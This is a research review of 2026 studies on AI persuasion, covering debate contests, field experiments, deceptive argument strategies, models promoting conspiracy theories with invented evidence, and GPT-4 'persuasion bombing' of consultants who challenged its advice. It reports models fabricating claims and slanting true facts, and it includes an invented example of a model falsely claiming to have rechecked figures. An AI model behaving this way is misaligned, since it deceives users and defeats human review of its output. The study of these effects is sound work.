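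This evidence suggests that false claims persuade about as well as true ones. This is a problem because training that rewards only persuasion does nothing to discourage false claims. Instructing a model to stick to the truth is a separate test, and it matters most when the model has to defend a false position.

### Debaters and canvassers

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, models should have an advantage over people, who type slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers instructed all of them to use facts in the three experiments on political opinion. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The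 control group chatted with a model about a topic unrelated to politics.

The researchers sought out skilled opponents. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

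| Human persuaders | Their belief shift (points) | The models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could be chance. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

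Before coaching, a debater typically took a minute and a half to write 54 words, while a model wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated these models about 12 points lower on the strength of their arguments and on how much they taught, but only about 7 points lower on making participants feel understood.

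This is stronger evidence than the correlations in the *Science* paper because the researchers intervened. But the limit changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment cannot show that the claims alone made the difference. The rules also slowed the humans down by preventing them from pasting in text or starting to type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser with a file of prepared answers might have done better.

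Participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, as they did from accurate ones. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion, so participants were not resisting inaccurate claims more than accurate ones. Greater persuasiveness does not always require less accuracy, however, because some of the models were more accurate on average than the humans they out-persuaded.

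In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and 21p more after talking to the model. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary donations.

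Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 to share, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

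### Less chance to argue back

A model that makes 37 claims over six or seven exchanges makes about six per reply, so a user who answers one leaves about five unanswered before the next reply adds six more. Checking each claim for one minute would take 37 minutes, but the typical conversation lasted 14. Users can still easily reject the source or close the chat, but rebutting each claim becomes impractical. A professional who questions a model's work can face the same problem.

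Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the long, fast messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate and dispute them. Psychologists have found that opinions formed with little thought tend to fade sooner, so if this explanation is right, the models' effects should have faded faster than the humans'. Instead, the models kept 14% of their original effect and the humans 5%, but so little of either effect remained that the comparison is only a rough test. A better test would show everyone the same claims and vary how long they have to reply.

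People may also be less willing to argue with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, but a model wrote the replies in both cases. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and were more easily persuaded.

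Tomaino traces this to a belief that an AI's position is fixed, so trying to change it is pointless. The DebunkBot user who wrote "I can't argue with a computer" seems to have felt the same, though that user was angry, and people rarely get angry about when to exercise. The tendency probably explains little of the models' lead over the debaters, since those participants did not know what they were talking to. It could add to a chatbot's influence in ordinary use, when people know they are talking to an AI.

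### Effects outside the laboratory

If models out-persuade professionals, their influence should show up in elections. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for it in the American midterms of November 2026 and found very little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet in key races the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign used chatbots to text voters and got replies from 1.7% of them, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more.

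The polling comparison is weak evidence because too many other things affect an election and because it involves advertisements rather than conversations. Tadepalli also cites an early OpenAI report on five foreign influence operations, none of which reached a real audience, but these also mostly posted messages instead of holding long conversations.

The texting figures are more useful because they show how few people stay in the conversation. Of 100,000 voters, 1,700 would reply and at most 340 would keep talking for an hour. Even if all 340 changed their vote, no poll would detect it. The lack of a swing is therefore good evidence that the texts engage few people, but almost no evidence of how the long conversations affect those who have them.

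Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Experiments largely remove the first problem by paying people to take part. They also attract people who are willing to discuss politics with a stranger or a chatbot, and Tadepalli suspects that these people hold their views less firmly than others do.

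Competing messages are another reason to expect smaller effects in a real campaign. Participants in the British experiments heard from only one side during the conversation, while voters also hear from the other side, which can use the same models, and from friends and the news. Competing messages may also have caused some of the fading in effects over the following months.

The best evidence for the objection is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and 3,160 American voters used it for a month before the experiment began. Then, for eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this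 only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per session.

After eight weeks, these participants' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The two effects would correspond to shifts of roughly 1 and 21 percentage points in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, though the first could easily be zero.

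The secret instructions had few chances to work. People in the group were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers had expected nearly all of them to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the app, which raised the figure to 60%.

Low exposure explains only part of the result. If the whole effect came from the 60% who encountered the topic, their opinions moved by about 0.06 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.6), which is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets is a much weaker attempt at persuasion than a debate. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments like the British ones probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and users and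 regulators would notice.

The same experiment supports the narrower worry that a slanted assistant can change minds once the user is discussing a topic, even if it rarely gets to choose the topic. In the third week, before the basic income test began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had instructions to present social media favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote, or like Mira whether to take magnesium, is already giving the topic the attention that a campaign struggles to get.

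Campaigns' use of chatbots outside the laboratory is also recent. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns in the 2026 midterms as still experimenting with chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter this way costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 with traditional methods. Campaigns are likely to keep trying at those prices, and a few hundred votes can decide a close local race.

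Linch adds that experiments may understate what models can do, because researchers face ethical limits that a manipulative campaign would ignore. But Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects, and places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and holding public attention. The debaters lost at a much narrower task, a text conversation with a stranger who had agreed to talk.

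## Arguments from models allowed to deceive

When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it fabricated hardly any more than before, so their test could not show whether lying helps persuade people. Two studies from 2026 come closer to answering this. In one, people read short arguments that each used a particular kind of deception. In the other, models argued for or against conspiracy theories in conversation, mostly with permission to invent evidence.

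### Eight deceptive strategies

Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, began by identifying which kinds of deception models use. They started with 840 arguments that Anthropic had collected by telling five of its Claude models to defend claims on disputed issues and to deceive freely. They then gave the same task to five models each from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families. Each model wrote three arguments for each of 56 claims, making 840 per family and 3,360 in all.

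Two people and three models examined every argument, named its main deceptive pattern and quoted the sentences that showed it. No model examined arguments written by a model from its own family. Experts merged the labels into 79 candidate strategies, dropped any that were not both persuasive and deceptive, and combined the rest into eight.

| Strategy | How it works | Example | What is wrong with it |
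|---|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or picks data selectively | A WHO report supposedly found that 15% of imported medicines are counterfeit or substandard | Fabrication or selective evidence |
| Authority misuse | Invents credentials or endorsements, or quotes experts out of context | The Nobel laureate Eric Kandel supposedly praised AI companions | Fabrication and false authority |
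| Appeal to social norms | Treats majority opinion or tradition as proof | Most developed countries already register drones, so we should too | The majority may be invented, or real but beside the point |
| Topic manipulation | Distorts the other side's case or attacks its supporters | Critics of anti-ageing therapy are protecting their own interests | Misrepresents opponents |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps a claim vague and leaves others to disprove it | The side effects of banning petrol cars are mostly speculation | Shifts the burden of proof |
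| Logical fallacies | Draws a conclusion that the premises do not support | Journalists answer for their articles, so platforms should answer for users' posts | Faulty reasoning |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses strong feelings to bypass judgement | Geoengineering is the last hope of sparing our children 50-degree heatwaves | Emotion in place of evidence |
| Manipulative framing | Uses loaded words and metaphors | Anti-ageing treatment is "a beacon of hope for all humanity" | Slanted description |

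Only information manipulation and authority misuse typically involve fabrication. A model can also invent a majority, but the drone example may be true and still be weak evidence on whether registration is a good idea.

The taxonomy describes the forms deception took, but it can't be used to estimate how often models deceive, because the coders had to name a deceptive pattern in every argument. It also has no category for a chatbot that claims to have rechecked its sources, as Mira's did. A model has little reason to bluff in this way when writing a one-off argument, because nobody can ask whether it is sure.

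### Which strategies beat the facts

To compare the strategies, Yeo and colleagues randomly assigned 602 people, mostly Americans, to ten groups of about 60. Eight groups read arguments that each used one strategy. A ninth read arguments combining emotional manipulation, information manipulation and manipulative framing, and a control group read purely factual ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the arguments, which were 250 to 300 words each. Everyone read ten arguments on topics such as lab-grown meat and drone registration, five supporting their own view and five opposing it. They rated a claim from 1 to 7 before and after each argument.

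The researchers scored each change with a persuasion success index:

PSI = S × D × (rating after − rating before)

S is +1 if the person started out agreeing with the claim (5 to 7) and −1 if they disagreed (1 to 3). D is +1 if the argument supports the person's view and −1 if it opposes it. Suppose Mira gives a 6 to the claim that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, reads an argument against it and drops to 4. Her score is (+1) × (−1) × (4 − 6) = +2. If she had risen to 7, her score would have been −1, a small backfire. The index is therefore the number of points someone moves in the argument's direction, and any score above zero counted as a success.

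Four strategies succeeded significantly more often when the argument opposed the reader's view.

| Strategy | Success when supporting the reader's view | Success when opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | 35.2% | 69.7% |
| Uncertainty exploitation | 28.2% | 57.3% |
| Authority misuse | 27.0% | 39.7% |
| Topic manipulation | 27.3% | 39.0% |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that deception is most effective when it contradicts what people already believe. But the scale creates some of the difference between opposing and supporting arguments. Someone who starts at 6 on the seven-point scale can move only one point towards stronger agreement, but five points towards disagreement. People who give a strong rating also tend to give a milder one when asked again, which counts as a success for an opposing argument and a failure for a supporting one. The choice of topics adds to the problem,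 because the researchers picked the ten on which earlier raters had most often been neutral, and a person who starts at a neutral 4 has no view for an argument to oppose.

The comparison with the control group is more informative, since the factual arguments were measured on the same scale. Among arguments that opposed the reader's view, Yeo and colleagues report that only information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation shifted people's views more than facts did. They report no such advantage for the other six strategies, and the combination did no better than the strongest strategy alone. Most kinds of deception were therefore not clearly more persuasive than facts, though with groups of 60 the study could have missed a modest advantage.

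The result for information manipulation seems to conflict with the British experiments, in which false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. The invented figures may have been more striking, or the difference may come from how the arguments were written. The same model wrote all the arguments, only 20 for each strategy, and those with invented figures may have contained more figures than the factual ones.

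### Doubting the figures and accepting the story

The reasons people gave most often for changing their minds were that the argument felt like logical reasoning (52.8%) and that it showed them a new perspective (49.1%). Yeo and colleagues then asked ten people to think aloud while reading arguments that used the two most effective strategies.

Several participants noticed the dubious evidence but changed their views anyway. One thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" but found the situation believable without the numbers. Another opposed a ban on petrol cars until an argument claimed that switching to electric vehicles would cut toxic pollutants by over 90%. This person did not know whether the figures were real but said "I guess it could be like that", and moved from strong opposition to neutral.

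These readers resisted only part of the message, discounting the statistic but still accepting the claim it supported. That isn't always a mistake, because electric cars do produce less exhaust whatever the exact figure. But if people accept a claim without relying on the statistic, correcting the statistic may do little to change their minds.

Uncertainty exploitation moved the question to a future that nobody could check, or from a personal problem to a larger one. A participant who had worried about drones carrying hidden cameras came to support regulation after reading about collisions with aircraft. Another said that "no one knows the future" and that there was a fear of it. But aircraft collisions are a legitimate concern, and some of this strategy's success may have come from good arguments that people had not heard before.

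One-sided arguments could also provoke resistance. One participant wanted to hear both sides but got only arguments in favour, started thinking of counterarguments and ended up slightly more opposed. Another wanted the model's response to the flaws in their own reasoning, which a chatbot could give but a single message could not.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the original DebunkBot experiment, adapted its design in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated theirs between 25 and 75 out of 100, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that information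 in the study might not be accurate.

The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to stop refusing harmful requests. Its instructions were to make the most compelling case it could, argue as a confident expert and persist if the user changed the subject. They also allowed it to invent evidence, whichever side it argued.

Belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. In the second experiment, with 814 people, the ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so OpenAI's safeguards made no measurable difference.

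One participant began with a rating of 49 for the theory that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. The model cited supposedly classified documents and independent laboratory tests that had found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air. By the end, the participant rated the theory at 99 and wrote that "everyone needs to stand up and help with change". Only 8% of those who heard the case for their theory moved 40 points or more.

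Costello and colleagues conclude that truth had no advantage on average. The gap of about 26 points between the two groups is strong evidence, because assignment was random. The split into a rise of 14 and a fall of 12 is less certain, because no group discussed something else. The theories also included one that nobody has disproved, that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

The model that argued against theories produced more of the very large changes, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points. Costello and colleagues see this as a possible advantage for truth, but participants started at about 55 on average, so more of them had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40.

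In both experiments, people rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories more highly than the one that debunked them. In the first, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.1 out of 5, against 3.8 for the debunking model, and found it more informative and more collaborative. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and 0.37 after debunking. The promoting model had a social advantage because it affirmed a theory that the participant had found at least partly credible. Participants also found the two models about equally unbiased, so liking the conversation did not protect them from a model that was inventing evidence.

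The paper is inconsistent about which model people rated more favorably. The debunking model received better ratings in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, but the discussion repeats the claim that people preferred the promoting model. The first two experiments have clear results when analyzed separately, but it is unclear whether the pattern holds for newer models.

### Messages and conversations

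The two studies differ in method as well as subject. Yeo and colleagues' participants read each argument in about a minute and could not reply. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people typically sent four or five messages and received 820 to 2,580 words in reply, depending on the experiment. Yeo and colleagues controlled the kind of deception, while Costello and colleagues let the model choose its own. Only Yeo and colleagues had a control group that read honest arguments for the same side.

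Deceptive AI arguments may keep much of their effect without a conversation. In a second experiment in *Just the facts*, with 903 participants, one tailored message reduced conspiracy beliefs by 10.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and a full conversation reduced them by 13.1 points more. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. In the British experiments, too, reading an argument had most of the effect of talking to GPT-4o.

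Those comparisons used models that were not trying to deceive, and a deceptive one may gain more from conversation. Yeo and colleagues suspect that emotional appeals and false authority need time to build trust, which would explain why these tactics did poorly in a one-minute reading task. They also worry that when users ask for the other side of the argument, a deceptive model could give them a weak version of it, and they would think they had weighed both sides.

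A single conversation, like a single message, also gives people no chance to learn from an adviser's record, which repeated advice would.

### Correction after deception

Before leaving, everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript and the deceptive model's instructions and rebutted each false claim.

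After the correction, people were less convinced of their theory than they had been at the start, by about six points in the first experiment and three in the second. In the fourth experiment, participants who had heard an AI argue against their theory also received a correction, and their beliefs did not rebound. This would suggest that people were not just rejecting whatever the previous AI had told them, provided that the correcting model challenged errors in the case against the theory as hard as errors in the case for it.

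Few people deceived by a chatbot would get help like this. The correction came immediately, from a model that had been given every claim it had to rebut and the instructions behind them. Nobody contacted the participants later to see whether the effect lasted. The design also cannot separate the effect of the notice from that of the conversation, which matters because a notice is much easier to provide.

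At the end of the study, Yeo and colleagues told participants only that the arguments might have contained fabricated information. Their interviews give some reason to doubt that this is enough, since people had kept believing the story while doubting the figures. Someone who had read a false claim about imported medicines would not have been told that this particular claim was false.

### Who was easier to mislead

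Yeo and colleagues found that people who said they were more familiar with a topic changed their view less when an argument opposed it. The difference was largest for uncertainty exploitation, where each standard deviation of extra familiarity went with about 0.67 points less movement on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.36 points for information manipulation.

This is plausible because knowing more makes it easier to counterargue. But the researchers asked people how familiar they were with the topic instead of testing their knowledge, and people who wrongly feel well informed may also be hard to persuade. It is unclear whether familiarity weakens false arguments more than factual ones. Its effect varied between strategies, though the evidence for this was modest (p = 0.032).

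The researchers also gave participants three puzzles that test whether people question an answer that comes to mind easily. High scorers were more resistant than low scorers to topic manipulation (by 1.73 points) and manipulative framing (by 0.84 points). Both tactics depend on the reader not noticing that the topic has changed or that the framing is slanted.

Involvement, meaning how important people said a topic was to them, made no clear difference overall. Yeo and colleagues write that less involved people were easier to sway with emotional manipulation and manipulative framing, but the coefficients they report are positive. If these are read in the same way as the coefficients for familiarity, they would mean that more involved people moved further.

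Trust in AI made no clear difference in their study either (p = 0.106), but in the conspiracy experiments it was the strongest personal predictor. Costello and colleagues estimated how much more strongly each person would believe a theory after hearing the case for it than after hearing the case against it. This gap averaged 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. It was 5.4 points wider for each standard deviation of trust in AI and 4.2 points narrower for each standard deviation of AI use. It was also slightly narrower among more educated participants. Politics, religion and age made no reliable difference.

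*Just the facts* reports that in the debunking experiments, too, people who trusted AI more moved further, by about two points for each step on a seven-point scale. Trust therefore seems to make people easier to move towards the truth as well as away from it. Frequent users' resistance is harder to interpret. They may have learned from seeing models make mistakes, or they may differ from occasional users in some other way.

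### An instruction to be accurate

In their third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues withdrew GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and told it that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments", whichever side it argued. The model debunked conspiracy theories as effectively as before but was much less effective at promoting them.

In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not really argue for it. It often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by an average of 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, belief rose by roughly eight points, 64% of the effect ordinary GPT-4o had when it was allowed to invent claims. Together, these figures imply an average rise of only four or five points across all the conversations. The conversations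 in which the model did not promote the theory and the weaker arguments in the rest each explain about half of the drop from ordinary GPT-4o's effect.

This is the most hopeful result in the study, but the comparison is harder to interpret than those within each experiment. The researchers added the instruction and removed the permission at the same time, so either change could explain the difference. They also compared separate groups recruited for different experiments. The average age was 59 in the second experiment and 48 in the third, although age did not seem to affect how easily people were persuaded.

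The instruction also doesn't protect against an operator who wants to deceive, since that operator would leave it out. Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. To stop such an operator, a model would need to refuse to lie even when its instructions allow it.

### Four newer models and one that refused

The fourth experiment tested this with 1,272 people and four of the most advanced models at the time. All four models had their developers' normal safeguards and explicit permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to promote a conspiracy theory. Claims count as false if they scored below 40 out of 100 in an automated fact-check, and the last column shows the change in the share of people who said they would post in support of the theory.

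| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) | Change in willingness to post (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in 15.6% of conversations. In another 62.5%, it argued against the theory the researchers had asked it to promote, leaving people less convinced of it. This shows that a capable model can resist an instruction to mislead without losing its ability to debunk, though GPT-5.2 was the only one of the four models that did so.

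Among the other three models, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to show a pattern, but this order suggests that more lying does not necessarily mean more persuasion.

Refusal also depends on the subject. To measure whether a model tried to persuade, Costello and colleagues used a method from *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which found that many leading models would argue for harmful positions when simply asked. An update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on subjects such as radicalisation, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. But Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories almost every time it was asked. Training a model to refuse the most extreme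 requests evidently does not stop it from arguing for less extreme falsehoods.

### What people were willing to post

Someone who comes to believe a conspiracy theory may keep it to themselves. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. The researchers did not ask anyone to publish one, because that could have spread falsehoods.

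Among people who heard the case against their theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. The case for a theory had much less effect on what people would post. The increases for Claude, Grok and Gemini in the table could all be due to chance, even though those models raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

Costello and colleagues calculate that when the models followed their instructions, debunking changed posting about three times as much as promotion did. Across all conversations, the figure is 28 times, but this includes GPT-5.2, which mostly argued for the other side.

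They think people are more careful about what they say in public, because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. That would limit how far a deceptive chatbot's claims spread. But the same caution could affect what people tell researchers. Admitting on a survey that you would post about chemtrails may be more embarrassing than moving a slider from 50 to 70, and some people might still share the post with friends who agree with them. Private belief can also do harm without any posting, for example if it leads someone to refuse a vaccine.

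### Misleading with true statements

Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories somewhat. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A model can stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side so that the reader infers a connection.

Mira's chatbot could do this without inventing a trial. It could truthfully tell her that magnesium takes part in hundreds of chemical reactions in the body and that many adults eat less of it than recommended. If it left out that trials of magnesium for insomnia have been few and small, she might buy the tablets as confidently as if the Copenhagen trial had existed.

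Models that were free to make false claims could persuade people without relying on them. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, not far below the overall averages. Some of those conversations may have been about theories with more real evidence behind them. Under the truth instruction, the most accurate quarter raised belief by only 5.1 points, so the instruction probably did more than remove falsehoods. It may also have led the model to concede more or argue less forcefully.

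*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also links misleading statements to successful persuasion. The odds of success were about 1.6 times as high when a persuader used them, and the link was slightly stronger for flattery. These are associations, and flattery in particular may come either before or after someone agrees.

A model may slant true information even without permission to deceive. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios in which someone had a decision to make, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each scenario came with three facts in favour and three against. The models summarised these facts once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. The instructions did not ask the models to mislead.

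The models rarely dropped the unfavourable facts. In the worst case, the balance shifted by the equivalent of one fact in about every 11 summaries. The models changed the order and wording more. They put favourable facts before unfavourable ones more often, by 4 to 17 percentage points depending on the model. They also made the wording more favourable, by the equivalent of turning 15% to 30% of the statements from neutral to positive. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

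Giannouris and colleagues did not show the summaries to readers, so it is unknown how much these changes would affect a decision. Their scenarios also made omission easy to avoid, because the models had only six facts to cover. A model arguing for a conspiracy theory has many more facts available and can leave out far more than it includes.

A fact-checker who examines one sentence at a time would miss most of this deception. Detecting it requires comparing the reply with a fair summary of the same evidence, as *JANUS* does. Outside a test, someone first has to decide which facts a fair summary would contain.

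## How models answered users who challenged them

In a study at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), management consultants questioned GPT-4's answers. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 responded to doubts by arguing harder, and they named this pattern "persuasion bombing". Other research has found the opposite problem, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user objects.

### Consultants who checked GPT-4's advice

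In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick logged every exchange between consultants and GPT-4 and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports that the consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment.

Accounts of the study differ on the number of consultants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, mentions 244, while Walsh mentions 72. The figures are consistent if 244 people did the task and 72 of them tried to validate GPT-4's answers. Yam, a lawyer who runs an AI training company, counts 132 validation attempts, slightly under two for each of the 72. Walsh's wording suggests that all 4,339 logged prompts came from the 72, or about 60 each. An average of about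 18 each across all 244 consultants is more plausible for a single business case.

On either reading, open challenges were rare, making up 3% of all prompts if each attempt was a single prompt. If the figures do fit together this way, 172 of the 244 consultants never tried to validate anything. For a company that relies on its staff to catch a model's errors, that is at least as worrying as what happened to the 72 who did.

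Kellogg, one of the researchers, describes three forms of escalation. When a consultant first questioned the advice, GPT-4 gave more statistics and information to support it. If the consultant pressed further, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency. After still more questions, GPT-4 used a wider range of tactics at once, and the conversation began to resemble a sales pitch. The researchers grouped the tactics under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal.

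| Appeal | What GPT-4 did | When the same move would be fair |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility (ethos) | Apologised for errors while treating them as minor, displayed its calculations, or blamed the user for missing data | The error really is minor, or the data really are missing |
| Logic (logos) | Added comparisons and precise-looking figures, and reframed its analysis to support the same conclusion | The figures are sound and bear on the objection |
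| Emotion (pathos) | Echoed the consultant's language, praised their input and wrote of "we" | The consultant is right and the advice changes accordingly |

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, which summarises the researchers' own article, adds that the amount of unrequested data could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own judgement. Users may see the extra data as a sign of diligence. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about manipulative patterns in chatbots and found that they sometimes accepted these as ordinary assistance.

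### An apology with the same recommendation

An invented exchange shows how the tactics can combine. Jonas, a consultant, gives GPT-4 sales figures for two clothing brands. Menswear sales rose from $40 million to $50 million, and womenswear sales from $60 million to $78 million. GPT-4 recommends menswear on the grounds that it is growing faster, at 35%. Jonas points out that a rise from $40 million to $50 million is 25%.

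GPT-4 apologises for the oversight, thanks Jonas for reading so carefully and corrects the figure to 25%. It says it has rechecked the growth of both brands. It adds an unrequested table of menswear market trends and concludes that menswear is still growing faster and remains the better investment.

The correction is accurate. But womenswear grew by 30% (18 / 60), so checking both brands properly would have reversed the ranking. The model's claim to have rechecked them is a bluff. The new table makes the reply look thorough but is irrelevant to the mistake, and the model keeps its recommendation even though the only reason it gave no longer holds.

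Keeping a recommendation after a correction can also be right. If womenswear had grown by only 20%, menswear would still lead at 25%, and GPT-4 should keep recommending it. But if GPT-4 had checked nothing, its claim to have rechecked would still be false. Jonas can tell whether the recommendation is right by doing one division. The BCG consultants had a harder task because their case involved a judgement about where to invest.

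One of the real replies that Walsh quotes is similarly ambiguous. GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and added, "it seems you did not provide any financial data". The researchers classify this as deflecting responsibility, but the remark would have been true and useful if the consultant had asked about the brands' finances without pasting in the figures. Readers would need to see the earlier messages to judge it.

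### Whether human checking is "compromised"

Many organisations plan to control AI errors by having a person review the output before anyone acts on it, an arrangement known as a "human in the loop". Lifshitz, another of the researchers, told Walsh that this "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". Newsroom America's *Harvard Gazette Highlights 'Persuasion Bombing' Risk as AI Spreads in Workplaces* (2026) reports that the Gazette repeated the warning in November 2026, describing persuasion bombing as a tactic that can make experts go along with mistakes.

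Randazzo told Walsh that the human is persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. But Walsh does not report how often consultants who challenged a wrong answer ended up accepting it. Without that count, a description of GPT-4's tactics does not show that the tactics worked or that human checking fails.

The wider BCG experiment offers some indirect evidence. On a complex managerial task that the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used AI were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer than those who worked without it. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, wrote that the tool's persuasive abilities make it hard to spot when it is a poor fit for a task. GPT-4 evidently misled people, but some of them may have accepted its first answer without question, in which case the remedy would be more checking.

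GPT-4 may also have appeared to defend its answers more strongly when people pushed harder because satisfied users stopped challenging it. Suppose 100 consultants each challenge GPT-4 once, and 60 stop because they get a satisfactory correction. The second round then contains only the 40 conversations in which GPT-4 had already defended its answer, so its replies would be more defensive on average even if they never became more defensive with any one consultant. Studying individual conversations reduces this problem because the researchers could see how the replies to one person changed. Still, they only observed who challenged GPT-4 and how. An experiment would randomly assign some consultants to object and others to carry on with the task.

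Another difficulty is that the classification counts an apology, a reason or an agreement as an appeal to credibility, logic or emotion, and a reply to an objection will usually contain at least one of these. A patient human analyst who was right would therefore score highly too. It would help to know how often GPT-4 used the same tactics when its answer was correct, and whether it used fewer when it changed its mind.

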